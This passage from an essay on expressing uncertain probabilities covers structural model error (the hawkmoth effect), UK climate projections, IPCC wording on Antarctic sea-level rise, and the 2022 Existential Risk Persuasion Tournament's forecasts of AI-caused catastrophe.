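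Errors about the present grow in the same way, which is the butterfly effect. The senior apprentice can handle them with probabilities. She runs the true equation from 1,024 starting points that fit her measurements, then counts how many end up in each of 32 equal slots between empty and full. The freshman does the same with his equation. In the paper's example, his probabilities were close to hers after two and four weeks, but after eight weeks the two sets barely overlapped, and he gave a very low probability to what actually happened. The paper repeats the exercise from 2,048 random starting states. At eight weeks, his probabilities agreed with hers in only about a quarter of the cases, and in almost half they were about as badly wrong as in the first example. Frigg and colleagues call this the hawkmoth effect, a name coined by Erica Thompson.

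The freshman then opens a casino and takes bets on which slot the pond will be in four weeks later, when his probabilities still look good. He sets the payouts from those probabilities. Nine gamblers, who know nothing that he doesn't, start with £1,000 each. Each always bets a tenth of his money on slots that the freshman gives a probability in a certain range, such as 1/16 to 1/8. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them have multiplied their money at least tenfold. When the researchers simulated 2,048 such casinos, each with £1 million, most went bust within a few rounds and the last closed after 40.

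The freshman loses so quickly because small probabilities mean large payouts. Suppose he gives one slot a 50% chance when the truth is 47%. He pays £2 for each winning £1 bet, so he pays out 94p on average for every £1 he takes and makes a small profit. If he gives another slot 1% when the truth is 4%, he pays £100 for each winning £1 bet, so he pays out £4 on average for every £1 he takes. He is wrong by three percentage points in both cases, but only the second error ruins him. Someone who prepares for disasters has the same problem, because the most harmful mistakes are the ones that make a real danger look negligible.

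Frigg and colleagues suggest that the freshman should never offer odds that imply a chance below some floor. A floor of 5% stopped five of the seven winners, and a floor of 20% stopped them all. Under the 20% floor, if his model gives an event a 95% chance, he keeps that figure but counts the chance that it doesn't happen as 20%. The two add up to 115%, so they are no longer probabilities. This is sensible for a casino or an insurer, who can charge customers for the excess. The paper leaves open how a government should use such figures to choose between two flood walls.

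### How far the fish pond generalises

The pond example shows that a small structural error can make a set of probabilities badly wrong, but not how often this happens. Frigg and colleagues draw on mathematical work on structural stability. A system is structurally stable if any small enough change to its equations leaves its pattern of behaviour essentially unchanged. They argue that modellers should assume their models lack this property until they can show otherwise, though they admit they know of no rigorous proof that probabilities from structurally unstable models are generally wrong.

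Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, reply that a lack of structural stability means only that at least one nearby equation behaves differently in kind. It doesn't mean that most nearby equations do, or that any of them gives a large error. The solar system isn't structurally stable either, but astronomers predict the planets' positions very well.

They also object to calling the freshman's equation "close" to the truth. The pond example measures closeness by the largest gap after one week. By that standard, adding a small amount of any function to the freshman's equation produces another equation that counts as close to it. Some of these equations will give very inaccurate predictions, but nobody has shown that climate scientists make mistakes of that kind. *Missing the Forest for the Fish* (2022) similarly treats the pond as an argument by analogy and looks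 for differences between it and the models scientists use.

These replies are strong against a general rule that small structural errors make models useless for probabilities. They are weaker against the pond example itself, because few errors of the freshman's size are likely to stay harmless for long in a system that keeps doubling small gaps. But the freshman was forecasting the pond's state in a particular week, whereas climate scientists mostly forecast averages over decades. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two apprentices' probabilities were similar again, because both had settled into the pond's long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues respond that two similar equations needn't have similar long-run patterns, and that a warming climate never settles into one.

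Winsberg and his co-authors accept that a model's structure sometimes matters more than anything else. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, for example, the European weather centre's ensemble predicted its landfall accurately, while the American ensemble predicted that it would head out to sea. But they want to judge models case by case, on the evidence, and see no reason for every modeller to disprove a hawkmoth effect first. Frigg and Smith replied in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths* (2022) that these criticisms fail, and restated their position.

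Who should bear the burden of proof depends mainly on whether the forecasts have a track record. Weather forecasters can compare thousands of probabilities with what happened and correct a model that keeps going wrong, so Winsberg's case-by-case approach works well for them. The evidence he asks for will often be missing where the dispute matters most, because nobody can make such comparisons for London's rainfall in the 2080s or for a catastrophe that would happen only once.

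### The UK's local climate projections

In 2009 the UK published the UKCP09 climate projections, which gave probabilities for squares 25 km wide up to the end of the century. A planner could look up the hottest day of summer or the wettest day of winter, and might get different answers for London and Oxford. Under a medium emissions scenario, the central estimate was that London's summer rainfall would fall by 20 to 30%.

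Scientists at the Met Office, Britain's weather service, started with a global climate model that had hundreds of adjustable settings. Experts picked 31 that seemed crucial and gave a plausible range for each. The team ran a simplified version of the model 280 times with different settings, then added 17 runs of the fuller version. In the simplified version, the ocean was 50 metres deep everywhere and had no currents of its own. Since 297 runs can't cover every combination of 31 settings, the team used a statistical tool called an emulator to estimate the results of the remaining runs. A regional model then turned results for squares about 300 km wide into the local figures.

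UKCP09 did try to allow for structural error. The team treated each of twelve other climate models in turn as if it were the real world, found the settings that brought its own model closest to that model, and recorded the remaining gap. It then used the twelve gaps to estimate how far its own model was likely to be from the real climate, and widened its probability distributions accordingly.

This is an ingenious way of meeting the first premise, but it works only if the other models differ from the Met Office's model in roughly the way that reality does. The comparison can't detect an error that all the models share. The team acknowledged this and called its estimate of structural error a likely lower bound. Frigg and colleagues argue that a lower bound isn't enough, because the whole distribution may be in the wrong place. They compare the method to predicting Mercury's orbit with a set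 of Newtonian models. The orbit departs slightly from what Newton's laws predict, and nobody could work out by how much from the differences between the models.

An internal review of UKCP09 led by Brian Hoskins noted, for example, that the global model was poor at simulating blocking, in which a stalled weather system holds the same conditions over Europe for days or weeks. The review warned that no later statistical step, however complex, could make up for such errors. A Londoner interested in future heatwaves would presumably want to know this before relying on a figure for her own part of the city.

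There was also a dispute over whether anyone was supposed to rely on the figures. An anonymous referee told Frigg, Smith and Stainforth that they were attacking a straw man, because the UKCP09 team knew the limits of its work and had only promised "as much good information as possible". The official reports warned that the probabilities were themselves uncertain, but they also said that the projections could help with decisions on adaptation, and they came with worked examples on overheating in buildings, flood management and snowfall in Snowdonia. Frigg, Smith and Stainforth reasonably reply that a projection can't be fit for such decisions if it has no definite connection to the real world.

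This shows how the publishers encouraged people to use the numbers, but the third premise is about users, so supporting it would require evidence about them, such as how many water companies or councils took the numbers at face value. The scientists were not simply careless. As their critics point out, the project had fixed what it would deliver before anyone had published a workable method for producing it.

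### Ranges, possibilities and bounds

Most of the critics want scientists to make weaker claims rather than none. In 2007 David Stainforth and colleagues suggested using ensembles to identify a range of outcomes that planners shouldn't ignore. Scientists attach no probabilities to the outcomes inside this range, and the true uncertainty is at least as wide and probably wider. If the models give anything from a 50% fall in summer rain to no change, a water company should prepare for both and not rule out a 60% fall.

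The philosopher Gregor Betz distinguishes two standards for predictions that state only what is possible. Under the stricter one, a scenario counts as possible only after someone has shown that it fits with what scientists know, while under the looser one it counts until someone shows that it doesn't. The collapse of an ice sheet by 2100, for example, might fail the strict test because no reliable model produces it, but pass the loose one because nobody can rule it out. Joel Katzav, another philosopher, argues that climate models can at best reveal "real" possibilities, meaning futures compatible with the basic workings of the climate and not known to be false.

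For some decisions this is all that planners need. If a reservoir design works for every outcome in the range and costs little more than the alternatives, the company can build it without asking about probabilities, much as Lempert and colleagues advised. But if preparing for the driest quarter of the range would cost another £500 million, the company has to judge whether that quarter is probable enough to justify the money. If the climate scientists won't give a probability, someone in the planning department will have to, and she probably knows less about the climate. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares warnings about AI with those that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, similarly argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, people have to work with rough and contested expert probabilities.

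Weaker statements also don't stop readers from supplying numbers. In the studies that Petridis and colleagues reviewed, people took "possible" to mean about 37% on average. Someone who hears that the collapse of an ice sheet is "possible" may infer a much higher probability than any scientist would defend. A range without probabilities has the same weakness, since some readers will assume that the midpoint is the best estimate and others will plan for the worst end. The worry that people act on unsupported numbers applies to the numbers readers make up as well.

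The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in the food chain, asks its experts for probabilities wherever they can give them. Its *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* (2018) tells them to express the combined effect of as many uncertainties as possible as a probability or a range of probabilities, by calculation or by expert judgement. The question has to be defined well enough that an observation could in principle settle it. EFSA's scale uses most of the IPCC's words but gives them bands that don't overlap, so "likely" means 66–90%. Experts describe in words any doubts they can't include in the probability, and say what they have assumed about them. If they can't narrow the probability at all, they report the question as inconclusive.

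Under these rules, the engineer could publish "5–20%, assuming that the foundations have no hidden fault". This is more useful than "failure is possible" and more honest than a bare 10%. But a reader may remember the percentage and forget the assumption, just as UKCP09's users could have overlooked its caveats. EFSA also often has laboratory tests or monitoring data. Its guidance suggests that an institution can demand probabilities, but it is weaker evidence that those probabilities will be good when nobody knows the right model.

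### Widening a range by judgement

The IPCC has a simpler way of allowing for structural error than UKCP09's twelve comparisons. In 2013, Working Group I projected warming for the last two decades of this century, compared with 1986–2005. Under its highest emissions scenario, the models' 5–95% range was 2.6°C to 4.8°C. Treating the models as a random sample would have justified calling that range "very likely", but Working Group I called it only "likely", as it did for past warming in the same report, to allow for what the models left out.

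The range stayed the same, but the probability attached to it changed. The models alone gave a 10% chance that warming would fall outside the range, while "likely" allows a chance of up to 34%. Up to 24 percentage points of that is the authors' own allowance for error in the models. This roughly meets the first premise, because the published probability now covers structural error even though no model calculated the size of that error.

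The critics can hardly object to judgement as such. In a passage from *Escape from Model-Land* that Curry (2019) quotes on her blog, Thompson and Smith write that until the outcome is known, "the ultimate arbiter must be expert judgment". Their reason is that a model can't account for whatever it leaves out. Experts who know that the models simulate blocking badly can allow for it.

But the IPCC's allowance was crude. The panel made the same change for all four emissions scenarios, although models probably become less reliable as the climate moves further from what scientists have observed. The word "likely" also doesn't show whether the remaining probability is mostly above 4.8°C or below 2.6°C, a difference that matters greatly to someone building a sea wall. If the ensemble is in the wrong place, as Frigg, Smith and Stainforth fear, the panel would do better to move the range or extend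 it on one side, as Working Group I did in 2007 when it allowed for the carbon cycle.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Another way to handle structural error is to put a probability on every possible model and average their results. Frigg and colleagues reject this because nobody can define the set of all possible models, let alone decide how much weight each should get. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, avoid the problem by lumping together every way in which an argument could fail. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, then

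P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*).

The engineer used the same formula when she combined her model's 2.5% with her guess of 40%. A published risk estimate usually gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts this at one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is seriously flawed and, if it is, one chance in a thousand of catastrophe. The formula's second term is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The first row below shows this example, and the other rows vary it.

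| Published figure | Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of catastrophe if it is | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | About 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 10.04% |
| 10% | 1 in 5 | 50% | 18% |

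One in a thousand is probably too low an estimate of the chance that a typical argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received the scrutiny that papers in leading journals do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also suggest considering the theory, the model and the calculations separately. If a reader is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure that the model applies it adequately and 99% sure of the arithmetic, she should be about 98% sure of the whole argument. The remaining 2% chance of a flaw is far larger than one in a billion.

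Doubt about the underlying argument is a serious problem for anyone who publishes a tiny probability. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, speaking about the Large Hadron Collider, put the chance of a black-hole disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. That figure may follow from the physics, but to accept it as the overall probability, a listener would have to think it almost inconceivable that the physics was wrong in a way that mattered. Doubt about the argument can realistically only raise an estimate this small, since there is hardly any room below it.

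The formula therefore supports the first premise, that a model's probability isn't the probability of the event unless it allows for the chance that the model is wrong. But it counts against withholding numbers, because it shows how to correct a misleading figure with another figure, even when the inputs are rough. A reader who revises one in a billion to something like one in a million learns that the original figure was far too reassuring. She couldn't have learned that from a report that said only that a catastrophe was "possible". And where the published figure is already around 10%, a small doubt about the argument hardly changes it.

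The formula is least helpful under deep uncertainty, when its answer comes mostly from guesses, as the engineer's 10% did. More research can reduce the guesswork if it produces a second argument that doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. If each of two independent arguments has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Twelve climate models with the same flattened mountains don't reduce the risk in this way, because they share a flaw. If scientists have only one line of argument, they could at least publish their guesses beside the model's figure, so that a reader who finds a guess too optimistic can redo the calculation with her own.

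## Ice-sheet collapse as a test of the scales

The models behind the IPCC's sea-level projections omit, or give conflicting results for, Antarctic processes that could flood coastal cities. In every assessment since 1990, the IPCC has had to decide what to tell governments about these processes. At various times it has used a reassuring probability word, declined to give a probability, and put a caveat under a table. In 2021 it published a very high figure for sea-level rise and labelled it "low confidence".

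### Why Antarctic ice loss is hard to project

Most of the West Antarctic Ice Sheet rests on rock below sea level. At its edges the ice begins to float, forming shelves that press against islands and the sides of bays and hold back the ice behind them. When a shelf breaks up, it hardly raises the sea because it was already floating, but the ice behind it then flows faster. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy the shelves and then the ice sheet. He added that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic, according to *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023), a review of how the IPCC and others have described the risk.

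Much of the rock under the ice slopes downwards inland. As the edge of the ice retreats, it reaches thicker ice, which flows into the ocean faster and makes the edge retreat further. Glaciologists call this marine ice sheet instability. Marine ice cliff instability is a newer and more disputed idea. When an ice shelf disappears, it can leave a cliff of ice, and a cliff that stands more than about 100 metres above the water may collapse under its own weight. If that exposes a taller cliff, the taller one collapses too, and the failures continue inland.

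Nobody has observed a runaway collapse of this kind, so the arguments about it are indirect. *Climate model differences contribute deep uncertainty in future Antarctic ice loss* explains that such a collapse could account for very high sea levels in earlier warm periods and for the marks that icebergs scraped into the deep seabed as the last ice age ended. Sceptics answer that the high sea levels can be explained without it, that ice shelves may disappear too slowly to trigger it, and that floating debris may prop up the cliffs.

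Projections depend heavily on who is right. *The Ronne Ice Shelf survived the last interglacial* reports that, under the highest emissions scenario, most models predict Antarctica will add only a few tens of centimetres to sea level by 2200. One model that includes cliff collapse and assumes strong ocean warming predicts 5 metres. Structural uncertainty also produces a wide spread when models start from the same event. In a comparison that Schlemm took part in, modellers removed every Antarctic ice shelf at once, and the resulting sea-level rise over 500 years ranged from 1 to 12 metres.

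### The wording from 1990 to 2021

The IPCC treated a collapse as improbable in its first three assessments. In 1990 it called a rapid disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet "unlikely". In 1995 it judged the likelihood low, although it wrote that a lack of knowledge limited its ability to quantify the risk. In 2001 it called a major loss of ice during the 21st century "very unlikely". All three reports left rapid changes in the ice out of their projection tables.

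By the time of the 2007 report, glaciologists had published observations that their models couldn't explain. The IPCC responded by giving no probability for its projections of sea-level rise. For the highest emissions scenario, it published a range of 0.26 to 0.59 metres by the 2090s, which was the 5–95% spread of the models, and declined to call it likely. It noted in the column heading that the range excluded rapid changes in ice flow. In the underlying chapter, it estimated that faster flow could add up to 0.17 metres, but it didn't include this in the total. Adding it would have raised the top of the range to 0.76 metres.

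Kopp and colleagues report that some people called this refusal courageous, while others thought it would confuse readers because the range covered only some ice-sheet processes. Both views seem right. The authors had no basis for a probability and were honest about it, including in the text of the summary, which said they could give no upper bound. But 0.59 was the highest number in the table, and a hurried planner could easily have taken it for the worst case.

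The later reports returned to "likely" ranges. These are the figures for the highest emissions scenario in each report:

| Report | Main range for about 2100 | Status of the range | What the authors wrote about higher values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.26–0.59 m | Spread of models, no likelihood | Possible, with no probability or upper bound |
| 2013 | 0.52–0.98 m | Likely, medium confidence | A collapse in Antarctica could add up to several tenths of a metre (medium confidence) |
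| 2019 | 0.61–1.10 m | Likely, medium confidence | Antarctica could push the rise above the range (low confidence) |
| 2021 | 0.63–1.01 m | Likely, medium confidence | A rise approaching 2 m "cannot be ruled out" (low confidence) |

The reports measure the rise from different starting dates, but the last three are easy to compare. The IPCC's 2021 *Summary for Policymakers* gives 0.03 metres as the amount to add to its figures to match the starting date of the 2013 and 2019 reports. With that adjustment, the 2021 range is 0.66 to 1.04 metres, and its top is only 0.06 metres above the top of the 2013 range.

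The statements about higher sea-level rise changed far more. The IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report (2013) stated with medium confidence that an Antarctic collapse would add no more than several tenths of a metre this century. The Sixth Assessment Report (2021) stated that poorly understood processes in Antarctica and Greenland could together add more than a metre. A planner who had treated the 2013 limit as firm would have had to redo the plan.

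The "low confidence" in the 2021 statement must refer to the projections of a rise approaching 2 metres, though the wording doesn't make this obvious. It can hardly refer to the claim that such a rise couldn't be ruled out, since one credible study would be enough to establish that. But a reader could easily take the phrase to mean that the rise itself was improbable, as with the engineer's "low confidence".

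### The low-likelihood, high-impact storyline

The 2021 report produced several probability distributions for sea level, each based on a different way of estimating ice loss, and combined them in a probability box, or p-box. Suppose one study gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1 metre and another gives a 17% chance of a rise above 1.5 metres. The p-box gives a range of 1 to 1.5 metres for the rise that has a 17% chance of being exceeded, rather than averaging the two figures. This range is wider when the studies disagree more.

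One probability box combines two large comparisons of ice-sheet models. It has medium confidence and provides the "likely" range. A wider box adds the one model that includes cliff collapse and a survey of experts. It has low confidence because evidence for the extra processes was limited and agreement on them was low.

To show policymakers the wider box, they used a storyline, a description of physical events that could plausibly lead to an outcome. In this one, emissions are very high, Antarctica's ice shelves disintegrate earlier than projected, its cliffs and ice sheets become unstable over wide areas, and Greenland also loses ice faster than expected. The summary's graph of sea level shows the result as a dashed line well above the other projections. With a storyline, a city can work out what would happen to its tunnels and hospitals without first settling how probable the events are.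 *An integrated view on the uncertainties of sea-level rise, hazards and impacts*, a paper from 2025, recommends going further, with experiments that impose a collapse of West Antarctica and trace the consequences. It also recommends searching for early signs of collapse, but cautions that nobody yet knows how much warning they would give.

The storyline's label, "low-likelihood, high-impact", is harder to defend. A footnote defines such outcomes as those with a probability that is "low or not well known", and Kopp and colleagues point out that "not well known" is the part that matters for ice sheets. A reader who skips the footnote will think the IPCC judged the probability to be low rather than not well known. The dashed line also follows the highest 83rd percentile in the wider box, which means that at least one of the underlying distributions gives a 17% chance of an even larger rise.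 On the IPCC's scale, 17% is "unlikely" but too high for "very unlikely".

The confidence grades are also confusing because the IPCC's wider box has the lower grade, whereas in Bradley and colleagues' nested sets a wider range gets a higher one. The wider box contains the narrower one, so sea level must be at least as likely to end up inside it. The IPCC was grading the studies behind each box, which is consistent with its 2010 guidance, but someone who wants to know how safe it is to rely on a range could wrongly choose the narrower one.

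### Numbers for the same tail

The expert survey that went into the wider box had already given probabilities for very high sea levels. In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) asked specialists to estimate ice loss and combined these estimates using a formal method that weights the experts. With the other sources of sea-level rise added, the experts' combined judgment gave at least a 5% chance of a rise of more than 2 metres by 2100 under high emissions. Two metres is over twice the top of the IPCC's 2013 range. The 95th percentile for the ice sheets alone reached 7.5 metres by 2200. Bamber and colleagues recommended that planners use scenarios above 2 metres for this century.

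The difference between "about 5%" and "cannot be ruled out" can decide what gets built. Suppose a port can build a barrier that copes with a rise of 2 metres, or save £200 million by building a lower one that such a rise would overwhelm, causing £5 billion in losses. If the chance of that rise is 5%, the expected loss with the lower barrier is £250 million, so the higher one is worth the extra money. If the chance is 1%, the expected loss is only £50 million, which is less than the saving. The IPCC's statement is compatible with both probabilities.

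The experts' 5% also assumes high emissions. If the port's planners think there is only one chance in five that emissions will be so high, and that the chance of a 2-metre rise is negligible otherwise, their overall probability falls to 1% and the lower barrier becomes the better choice. The literature gives them little help with this adjustment, because current policies lead to emissions between the two scenarios for which the IPCC had low-confidence projections. One was a low scenario, in which the instabilities contributed relatively little, and the other was a very high one.

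Michael Oppenheimer and Robert Kopp, who helped write the survey, also worked on IPCC reports. The IPCC used the survey's results in its 2021 report but wrote that it could not robustly quantify the likelihood of higher seas. Experts who disagree about whether ice cliffs undergo runaway collapse can still each give a probability, and a formula can combine their answers, but the result depends on what they believed about the cliffs at the time. GlobalMass' *Plain language summary* of the survey names cliff instability as one of the poorly understood processes behind the high figures for 2200.

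### How planners read the statements

Kopp and colleagues examined five regional assessments that relied on the 2013 projections and were written without IPCC authors. As with temperature, the 2013 authors had called the models' 5–95% spread only "likely". They later explained that they meant the rise had about a two-thirds chance of falling inside the range. Four of the assessments instead took the range to have a 90% probability, and the fifth took it to have at least 66%.

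This mistake matters most at the top of the range. If the remaining probability is split evenly between the two ends, a planner who thinks the range covers 90% will allow for a 5% chance of a higher rise, when the intended figure was about 17%. The caveat about an Antarctic collapse did little to correct this. Four of the five assessments tried to account for such a collapse, but only one gave the IPCC's caveat as a reason. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that experienced planners knew about the danger from other sources and that those who relied on the IPCC alone could have missed it.

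Since 2019 the IPCC has advised planners to choose their figures according to how much risk they can accept. The "likely" range is often enough for something that can be changed cheaply later, such as a seafront path. For critical infrastructure, planners should also consider values above that range and low-confidence sources such as the expert survey. California gave similar advice in 2018, recommending the 83rd percentile for decisions with low risk aversion and an extreme scenario for those with extremely high risk aversion. This is close to Hill's rule for the two dams, which also uses a wider range when the stakes are higher.

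The 2021 report also put the low-confidence projections next to the medium-confidence ones in the chapter's main tables and graphs, so that planners would not miss them as they had missed the caveat. Kopp and colleagues think this will make planners' work easier, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet established whether it does. Many of them helped write the IPCC reports, so they are partly judging their own work.

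### Research on the cliffs since 2021

The cliff mechanism now looks weaker than it did in 2021. Until recently, every projection that included it came from one model with a simple rule for when cliffs fail. Morlighem, Goldberg and colleagues (2024), in *The West Antarctic Ice Sheet may not be vulnerable*, used a rule with a firmer basis in physics in three models and concluded that West Antarctica may not be vulnerable to runaway cliff collapse this century.

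Satellite measurements suggest something similar. SciTechDaily's *Something Unexpected Is Happening to Antarctica’s Collapsing Ice Cliffs* reports that Caroline Needell, Catherine Walker and Jeremy Bassis used more than 15,000 observations of Antarctic ice cliffs from 2019 to 2023. The average cliff was only about 30 metres high, so they looked closely at four that were roughly 100 metres or more. These collapsed, and the ice retreated faster than models had predicted, but the retreat soon stopped around places where the ground beneath the ice rose, which left thinner ice above it.

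Four cliffs over four years are limited evidence, and the ground does not rise inland everywhere. Thwaites Glacier, the largest Antarctic contributor to sea-level rise, sits on rock that slopes down inland, according to *Hard rocks and deep wetlands beneath Thwaites Glacier in Antarctica*. Geekweek's *Naukowcy zbadali tysiące lodowych klifów. Wyniki mogą zmienić prognozy* reports Needell and her co-authors' caution that glaciers may behave differently as the climate moves further from its past state.

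Other findings have made the outlook worse. Most models treat the place where a glacier starts to float as a sharp line, but seawater can push kilometres beyond it under the ice. *Sea-level contribution from Thwaites Glacier doubles in an observation-constrained ice-sheet model* describes a model that could reproduce Thwaites's recent retreat only when it included this intrusion. Including it roughly doubled the glacier's projected contribution to sea level, though only to about 3 centimetres by 2100. In *Subglacial water amplifies Antarctic contributions to sea-level rise*, the projected flow from the basin that includes Thwaites was nearly ten times as large by 2300 with one way of representing water beneath the ice as with the others.

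Glaciologists can disagree even about a collapse that has already happened. Hektoria Glacier, on the Antarctic Peninsula, retreated by about 25 kilometres between January 2022 and March 2023. The team that studied it believes that much of this ice was resting on the ground, and points to earthquakes during the retreat as evidence. If the team is right, the speed was extraordinary. Christine Batchelor, an ice-sheet scientist who was not involved, told the NZ Herald (*Scientists record unprecedented Hektoria Glacier retreat in Antarctica study*) that if the ice was already floating, the event was much less unusual.

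### Whether the scale hides severe outcomes

The IPCC's record somewhat supports the charge that its language makes severe outcomes easy to overlook. The IPCC called a collapse "very unlikely" in 2001, when it understood the ice too poorly to know. In 2007 it left the most worrying process out of the total, and in 2013 it put that process in a caveat that few planners seem to have used. Each report gave a clear range in its table and gave less prominence to whatever the IPCC couldn't quantify.

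The best reply is that the evidence didn't support a firmer statement, and research since 2021 strengthens that reply. If the IPCC had adopted a probability for 2100 that relied heavily on the cliff model, it might now have to lower that probability. The US government has already cut the highest sea-level rise in its planning scenarios for this century from 2.5 to 2 metres, based on the 2021 report. The 2013 limit of several tenths of a metre may even turn out to be right.

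Moving weak evidence into the main table may also lead readers to trust it as much as the figures next to it. For this reason, the scientists who advised Maryland took higher projections that included cliff collapse out of their table and described them in the text. ICCI, a group that campaigns on ice loss, wrote in its summary of the 2021 report, *IPCC Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) Release of WG1 Report*, that extreme losses from Antarctica "could lead to" 2 metres of sea-level rise by 2100, in a sentence with no confidence grade.

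But the reply only defends the IPCC's refusal to endorse a probability. It doesn't justify leaving the 0.17 metres out of the 2007 total without printing a second total that included it, or using "low-likelihood" for a probability that nobody knows. The IPCC could also have reported someone else's number without endorsing it, for example by writing, "In one survey, experts gave about a 5% chance of more than 2 metres by 2100 under high emissions. We have low confidence in this figure, because it depends on processes that scientists don't yet understand." Some readers would have remembered only the 5%, but the port's planners would have had a number to start from and a reason to check how their decision would change if it were 1%.

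## How catastrophic AI risk is stated now

No official body publishes a range for catastrophic AI risk like the IPCC's range for sea level, which gives planners worried about Antarctica a starting point for debating higher outcomes. Forecasters, surveyed researchers and individual philosophers have given probabilities, mostly without grading the evidence behind them. International assessments and AI developers mostly use words, leaving readers to guess what probabilities those words stand for.

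Readers of a statement about catastrophic AI risk need to know what might happen, by when, how probable it is and how good the evidence is. The probability can change greatly with the choice of event and time period. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026), a paper on how to apply the EU's main AI law, explains that the probability of harm from the same AI system can be low or high depending on how the assessor defines the event. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of helping someone cause a disaster, and the chatbot has a billion conversations a year. If the conversations are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one will help someone cause a disaster within the year. On the IPCC's scale, the disaster is "exceptionally unlikely" in any one conversation but "more likely than not" over the year.

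### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The most detailed numbers come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* summarises the results. Of the 169 participants, 89 were experts, mostly on particular dangers such as AI, nuclear war or pandemics. The other 80 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasts on questions that resolve within about two years. Participants could earn money for forecasting well and for persuading others.

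The organisers defined their events tightly. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000. These were the median forecasts for 2100, with the two figures for AI-caused extinction as Longterm Wiki lists them:

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | About 2% |
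| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The experts and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other danger. On the IPCC's scale, AI-caused extinction would be "extremely unlikely" by the experts' figure and "exceptionally unlikely" by the superforecasters'. Both terms sound dismissive of a grave outcome, which is the problem Kent saw with "improbable".

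The figures come with no grade for the evidence behind them, and some readers looked for one in the narrow 95% confidence intervals around the medians. One reader of the announcement noticed that the upper end of the superforecasters' interval for total extinction risk was only twice the lower end. Another replied that the interval shows how precisely the sample estimates the median forecaster's answer. It doesn't show how unsure the forecasters were about extinction. If everyone in a large group makes the same guess, the interval will be narrow even if none of them knows much.

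The experts may also not have been typical of their fields. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and that movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader speculated that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI might end the world. The organisers didn't claim that their experts were representative.

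The way the organisers asked the question may have mattered even more. In a separate survey of the public, people gave probabilities of extinction about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than when they answered in percentages. People who mean "possible but very improbable" may pick 1% from a percentage scale and one in a million from a list of odds. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, replying in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team. The employee expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, since most of the experts already had views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. This is plausible, but even a thousandth of the public's shift would change estimates by a factor of a thousand. There may also be no effect among experts, and only an experiment on them could settle the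 question.

Debate didn't bring the groups' views closer together either, and few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Those who gave high probabilities to catastrophe from AI also tended to give high ones to pandemics and nuclear war. Evidence about AI alone is unlikely to make someone more worried about nuclear war, so this pattern suggests that a general outlook on danger shaped many of the answers.

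### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them concerned AI systems' performance on mathematics problems (MATH), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), reading comprehension (QuALITY) and the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI did better on all four than most participants had expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

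| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts' better forecasts on these four questions are only weak evidence that they were also closer to the truth about extinction, because all four measured one trend, the rapid improvement of language models. Across all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, for example, and the experts missed by more on the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50.

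The organisers also found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions and their beliefs about each long-term risk. So far, then, nobody can use the short-term results to decide between the estimates of 3% and 0.38%.

The results support using medians. Individual participants were no more accurate than a simple rule predicting no change, whereas the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. But if most participants underestimated AI progress for the same reason, the median forecast would underestimate it too. Combining climate models has the same problem when they share a flaw.

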